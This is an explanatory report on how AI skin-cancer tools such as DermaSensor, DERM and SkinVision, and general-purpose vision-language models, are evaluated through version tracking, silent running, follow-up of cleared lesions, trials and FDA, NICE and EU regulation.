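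A provider can replace a model but keep its name, so a clinic may not know that its system has changed. Results from one version are only indirect evidence about the next, which may well be better. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a French platform for common skin diseases whose accuracy improved significantly between its first and second versions. When Ghent University Hospital found a sensitivity of 83% for SkinVision, a consumer app for checking skin lesions, the company noted in its *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent* that the data came from 2021 to 2023. The age of the data is a fair objection, but it applies equally to every favourable result from those years.

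The FDA addresses changes to a cleared device's algorithm in *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), a Federal Register order on skin-cancer devices for dermatologists and similarly trained doctors. The two devices it reclassified, MelaFind and Nevisense, have fixed algorithms. A company that alters its algorithm needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already cleared a plan that specifies the change. A company that builds a tool on another company's VLM would struggle to write such a plan, because it doesn't control when or how the model changes.

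At a minimum, a clinic would need to use a dated version of the model, store every answer, and resend a fixed set of images each week. Güler and colleagues found that two runs on the same image disagreed 10% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. If the normal rate is 15%, about 15 answers in 100 will differ from the stored ones by chance. The probability that 25 or more will differ by chance is less than 1%, so a result that high would be good reason to suspect an unannounced update. This check can miss a small change, especially one that affects only a rare kind of melanoma.

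Not every model update needs a new trial. A team can run the new version on the stored images from its earlier studies and compare the old and new answers case by case. If almost none of the referral decisions change, most of the old evidence still applies. If many change, the team should at least repeat the silent running before anyone relies on the new version.

### Outside images and silent running

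External testing uses images from clinics that supplied no data for training the model, choosing the prompt or setting the threshold. It is inexpensive and can rule out a poor tool early, but it still includes only patients whose images someone chose to take and keep.

In silent running, the tool receives every eligible patient's photographs as they arrive. The doctors work as usual and don't see its answers, so its mistakes don't harm patients. Enrolling patients consecutively prevents the team from leaving out awkward cases. It also exposes failures that wouldn't show up in a stored collection, such as blurred pictures, failed uploads, refusals and answers that arrive after the patient has gone home.

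Dropping unusable images can distort a study's results. HealthDay's *AI-Based Medical Device Has High Accuracy for Skin Cancer* reports a study of DERM+, software that reads dermoscopic images taken with a smartphone. The researchers recruited patients with lesions selected for biopsy and had images of 1,074 lesions from 983 patients. The software's quality check rejected 82 of these images (8%). In a clinic, those patients would still need a decision. If the rule is to refer them all, a fair analysis counts them as flagged, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

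Diagnostic tools are often less accurate in real use than on stored images. *From ABCD to AI* reports that apps with a claimed sensitivity of 95% on stored images often have difficulty reaching 80% when members of the public use them in prospective tests.

### Following up the lesions that the tool clears

A prospective study can overestimate a tool's sensitivity if only the flagged patients get a biopsy. Suppose a tool flags 470 of 1,000 lesions, including 19 of the 20 melanomas. If doctors biopsy only those 470, they will find only the 19 melanomas the tool flagged, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is actually 95%.

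Doctors can't reasonably biopsy hundreds of plainly harmless spots, so the team has to follow these patients instead, by examining them again after several months or searching a cancer registry a year or more later. According to the Federal Register order, the panel that advised the FDA generally wanted pathology as the reference, though some members would accept agreement among experts for certain benign lesions.

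The DermaSensor study avoided the problem by enrolling only lesions that doctors biopsied. DermaSensor reports that the study covered 1,005 patients and 1,579 lesions, 224 of them cancers, at 22 primary care sites in the United States and Australia. The device's sensitivity was 95.5%, compared with 83.0% for the doctors, and its specificity was 20.7%.

These figures imply that DermaSensor flagged about 1,290 of the 1,579 lesions, or 82%. Flagging 82% of lesions at random would have caught only 82% of the cancers, so the device did add information, but mostly through its negative results. Of the roughly 290 lesions it cleared, 3.4% were cancers, compared with 14% of all the lesions in the study and 17% of those it flagged. A doctor who has already decided on a biopsy therefore learns very little from an "Investigate Further" result.

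The low specificity partly reflects the choice of lesions. According to Innolitics, while tuning the algorithm, the company measured a specificity of 20.6% on harmless lesions that doctors had biopsied and 33.0% on ones they had not. Even 33.0% is low. The FDA's reviewers accepted the 20.6% because sensitivity was high and they judged that finding more cancers outweighed the extra referrals.

The company also tested doctors with and without the device. Their sensitivity rose from 82.0% to 91.4% in one study and from 80.5% to 86.3% in another, on pigmented lesions. But the studies showed only that the doctors' area under the curve was no worse with the device, so some of the gain in sensitivity may have come from doctors being more willing to refer patients.

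Even a study with hundreds of cancers can have few melanomas. The Hospitalist describes a second DermaSensor study, of 333 lesions at four dermatology offices, with a sensitivity of 96.67% for melanoma and a specificity of 26.22%. The published percentages are consistent with detecting 29 of 30 melanomas, which gives a Wilson interval of 83% to 99%. DERM+ detected 118 of 126 melanomas (93.7%), with an interval of 88% to 97%. That is a good result, but the true sensitivity could still be below 90%.

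### A referral tool for general practitioners

In this invented example, general practitioners see 1,000 suspicious spots, of which 20 are melanomas and the rest are harmless. A team wants to know whether the doctors should use a new tool when they decide whom to refer. These are the results for the doctors alone, the doctors with the tool, and a policy of referring everybody:

| Policy | Melanomas referred | Melanomas missed | Harmless spots referred |
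|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 17 | 3 | 300 |
| Doctors with the tool | 19 | 1 | 450 |
| Refer everybody | 20 | 0 | 980 |

The tool finds two more melanomas and adds 150 needless referrals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed melanoma is compared with a needless referral, which no accuracy study can settle. Let *w* be the harm of one needless referral as a fraction of the harm of one missed melanoma. The value of a policy is then

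melanomas referred − *w* × harmless spots referred

The tool is as good as the doctors alone when 19 − 450*w* = 17 − 300*w*, or *w* = 1/75. It is as good as referring everyone when 19 − 450*w* = 20 − 980*w*, or *w* = 1/530. So the tool is the best of the three policies only if a missed melanoma is between 75 and 530 times as bad as a needless referral. If one needless referral in three leads to a biopsy, and we count only the harm from biopsies, a missed melanoma must be between about 25 and 177 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

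Patients, doctors and whoever pays should agree on *w* before the study, because anyone who has seen the results can find a value that favours the tool. The right value also depends on the setting. A missed melanoma does less harm if the doctor sees the patient again in three months than if the patient never comes back. A needless referral does more harm where clinics are full, because it delays another patient's appointment.

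The choice of *w* also determines the acceptable miss rate. Suppose the group decides that one missed melanoma is as bad as 100 needless referrals. The doctors alone then get 17 points for the melanomas they refer and lose 3 for needless referrals, for a score of 14. Doctors using the tool lose 4.5 points for 450 needless referrals, so they must refer more than 18.5 of the 20 melanomas to score higher. Their miss rate must therefore be below 7.5%.

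If their true sensitivity with the tool is 95%, the team needs about 430 melanomas before the lower end of the Wilson interval exceeds 92.5%. At 2% prevalence, that requires about 21,500 patients, all with a biopsy or follow-up. If the true sensitivity is 98%, about 100 melanomas and 5,000 patients are enough. The study therefore needs far more patients when the true sensitivity is only slightly above 92.5%.

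The DermaSensor study needed far fewer patients because 14% of its lesions were cancers. But like any set of biopsied lesions, its sample left out melanomas that the doctors didn't suspect.

### Whether patients do better

A tool can be accurate without helping anyone, if doctors ignore it or patients would have come to the clinic anyway. *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* reports the first randomised trial of such an app in the general population. The Dutch team assigned 19,009 members of a health insurer either to free use of SkinVision, which rates a photographed lesion as low, medium or high risk with a CNN, or to their usual care. These are the results after a year, with the melanoma rates from MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*:

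| | Offered the app | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with any skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Diagnosed with melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Insurance claim for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Average cost per person | €63 | €47 |

The app clearly led to more care for harmless lesions, with about 13 extra people per 1,000 receiving it. Its effect on cancer detection is uncertain, because the interval for the difference runs from just below zero to almost nine extra cancers found per 1,000 people. Even with 19,009 participants, the percentages imply only about 50 melanomas, too few to tell whether the app helps find them.

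The trial may also have understated the app's benefit. Cancers and precancerous lesions were nearly three times as common among participants as among people who ignored the invitation. Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, told a conference that joining it may have prompted people in the comparison group to have worrying spots checked. If so, usual care in the trial was better than usual care elsewhere. The app's maker helped fund the trial, which makes the disappointing result more credible.

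Harm depends on what people do after a low-risk result. Wakkee's team asked 50 patients who wanted to see their doctor about a lesion whether they would still go if the app rated it low risk, and half said they would stay at home. Staying at home would save unnecessary appointments, but it would delay treatment for patients whose low-risk rating was wrong. Patients may not act as they predicted, and the team is now studying what they do.

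Better diagnosis doesn't guarantee better decisions by patients either. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes an experiment in which people looked at photographs of skin problems. Those who used an AI tool named the condition correctly 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who searched the web, but they had no better understanding of what to do next.

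Deaths from melanoma are too rare to serve as the main outcome in most trials. A trial can instead measure how thick the melanomas are at diagnosis, how long patients wait for treatment, and how many biopsies doctors do for each cancer they find. To detect a rise in sensitivity from 85% to 95%, as in the example above, a trial that randomises individual patients would need about 140 melanomas in each group, or 14,000 patients in all.

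Trials in general practice often randomise whole practices, so that a doctor doesn't have to use the tool for one patient and disregard it for the next. This requires even more patients, because patients at one practice resemble each other. DecenTrialz lists a trial of this kind at about 30 centres in several European countries, testing Dermalyser, a tool for primary care. It is planned to last 321 weeks, just over six years. A tool with a fixed algorithm can stay the same for that long, but most of the VLMs in the studies above were out of date within a year or two.

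### What regulators require

The FDA's order, which took effect in April 2026, moved MelaFind and Nevisense from its strictest class of device to the middle one, so new devices of the same type can reach the market with less paperwork. Under the order, a company has to show that:

- doctors using the device diagnose more accurately than doctors without it;
- the device alone has a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions likely to spread, unless the company can justify a lower figure;
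- there is a clinical reason to accept its specificity, for which the order sets no minimum;
- it works across ages, body sites and skin types, with separate results for each relevant group;
- it gives repeatable results with different operators and in difficult conditions.

The last requirement would be a problem for a VLM that changes its label on 15% to 25% of images over three runs. The order sets no minimum for repeatability, so the outcome would depend largely on what the FDA's reviewers accepted.

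The company must also collect data after release, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is enough. Most of the FDA's advisory panel thought there was too little information to set rules of this kind, and several members wanted to keep the stricter class. The FDA replied that the devices only assist trained doctors and that this limits the harm from a wrong answer. The order does not cover screening, triage or use by the public.

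Britain took a different approach with DERM, Skin Analytics' software for assessing lesions after a general practitioner has made an urgent referral. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on new treatments, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* shows that the recommendation still stood after a review in March 2026. The name DERM+ suggests that it is a version of DERM. If so, the melanoma result above supports the version NICE assessed only to the extent that the two give the same answers.

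The monitoring of DERM could repeat the problem of unverified all-clears. According to NICE's *The technologies*, hospitals can pay a discounted price of £35.90 per referral if they send the company the biopsy results for lesions that DERM assessed. Those results will show how often its warnings are right, but counting the cancers it wrongly cleared would also require tracing the patients who had no biopsy.

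Both authorities restricted use on dark skin. DermaSensor's training data included only 11 people recorded as Fitzpatrick type V or VI, and under its labelling, doctors should base referrals of pigmented lesions in types IV to VI mainly on their own concern. In Daly's *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, the founder of the company behind DERM explains that a dermatologist should review every patient with type V or VI skin. These restrictions are sensible, but patients with dark skin will benefit less until somebody collects the missing data.

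In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, and DERM has one as a class III device, the highest-risk class. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI systems, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The postponement doesn't remove the need for a CE mark.

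No regulator appears to have authorised a general-purpose VLM such as GPT, Claude or Gemini to diagnose skin disease. DermaSensor and DERM are dedicated devices with narrow uses, so their authorisations don't cover a chat assistant, even if it scored higher on the same images.

### Ten apps that people can already download

Consumer apps often reach the public without this sequence of studies. FDAnews' *Dermatology Apps Inconsistent, Not FDA Approved, Says JAMA Study* reports that none of the 41 dermatology apps researchers examined in late 2023 had FDA approval. A European review described in Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026) found that only 20% of apps linked to published evidence. That evidence included five randomised trials and six studies done after release.

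On 1 December 2026, the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a study led by Murad Alam of Northwestern University that tested ten AI apps. The team gave each app two photographs from each of 193 patients with at least one confirmed lesion. Гоменюк (2026), in *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, reports the results for the apps as they stood in April 2026. Sensitivity for cancers and precancerous lesions ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%, and specificity from 0% to 80%. Two apps reached a sensitivity of 90% and one reached a specificity of about 80%, but no app did both.

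High sensitivity means little if an app also flags every harmless lesion, which is a specificity of zero. Two apps caught every melanoma but cleared at most 15% of the other lesions. A dermatologist who was not part of the team told ABC News that another app missed all 20 melanomas (*Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use*, 2026).

Missing all 20 melanomas is enough to reject one app, since its true sensitivity is very unlikely to exceed 14%. The sample is too small to show that the other two are safe, because even an app that caught all 20 could still miss up to 14% of melanomas in wider use. The patients all had a confirmed lesion, so specificity might be better among people who photograph ordinary moles at home. Home photographs may also be worse, which could lower both sensitivity and specificity.

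An app can perform well overall and still miss most cancers. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes an Indian test of Aysa, a consumer app. The app's first three suggestions included the right diagnosis 86.1% of the time across 12 disease groups, but its sensitivity for malignant tumours was only 10%.

### When the alternative is waiting

This testing takes years, and people with undiagnosed cancers are waiting in the meantime. SkinVision (2026) stressed the shortage of dermatologists when it announced a trial with the Mayo Clinic, which the FDA requires before the app can enter the American market. The company has a commercial interest, but the shortage is real. An imperfect tool may do more good than harm if the alternative is a long wait or no doctor at all.

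UKAuthority's *AI powered skin cancer detection tool approved for conditional NHS use* reports about a million dermatology referrals a year in the UK. Of these, 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of the urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, which makes about 600,000 urgent referrals and 36,000 cancers. In PIF's *AI skin cancer system conditionally recommended for use in the NHS*, a NICE director says that DERM could halve the number of urgent cases that dermatologists have to see. If every hospital used it, this would free up to 300,000 appointments a year, but each percentage point of sensitivity lost would mean about 360 cancers wrongly cleared.

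Some of those appointments could go to people with cancer who are now waiting in the slower queue. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, one respondent wrote that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are on non-urgent pathways, and that the delays fall disproportionately on older, Black and Asian patients. NICE's committee accepted the unmet need. Counting only the cancers that DERM misses would therefore overstate its harm. But patients with type V or VI skin still have to see a dermatologist under the current terms, so they would benefit mainly from shorter queues.

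This argument works only for a tool that reduces the number of appointments. The tool in the general practice example added 150 referrals per 1,000 spots, and SkinVision led to more care for benign lesions. Where dermatologists are scarce, tools like these can lengthen the wait for everyone, including people with cancer who never used them.

Sending photographs to a human specialist can also shorten the queue, but its results vary too. *Teledermatology vs. Face-to-Face Dermatology for the Diagnosis of Melanoma* reviewed 27 studies and found sensitivities from 6.8% to 100%. To be useful, a VLM has to beat the service its patients would otherwise get, even if it doesn't match the best specialist in a good clinic. A trial should measure how well that service performs instead of assuming it.

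The case for early use is strongest where there is hardly any specialist care. Carrion, Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues (2025), in *OP44 Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Health Technology For Improved Access To Dermatological Care*, tested a World Health Organization app in Kenya, where frontline health workers see many tropical skin diseases but have few resources to manage them. Over five months, 40 participants uploaded 605 photographs, and the team compared the app's answers with a consensus diagnosis. In such settings, the fairest comparison is with the health worker's own diagnosis. A false all-clear can also do more harm, because the patient may not be seen again.
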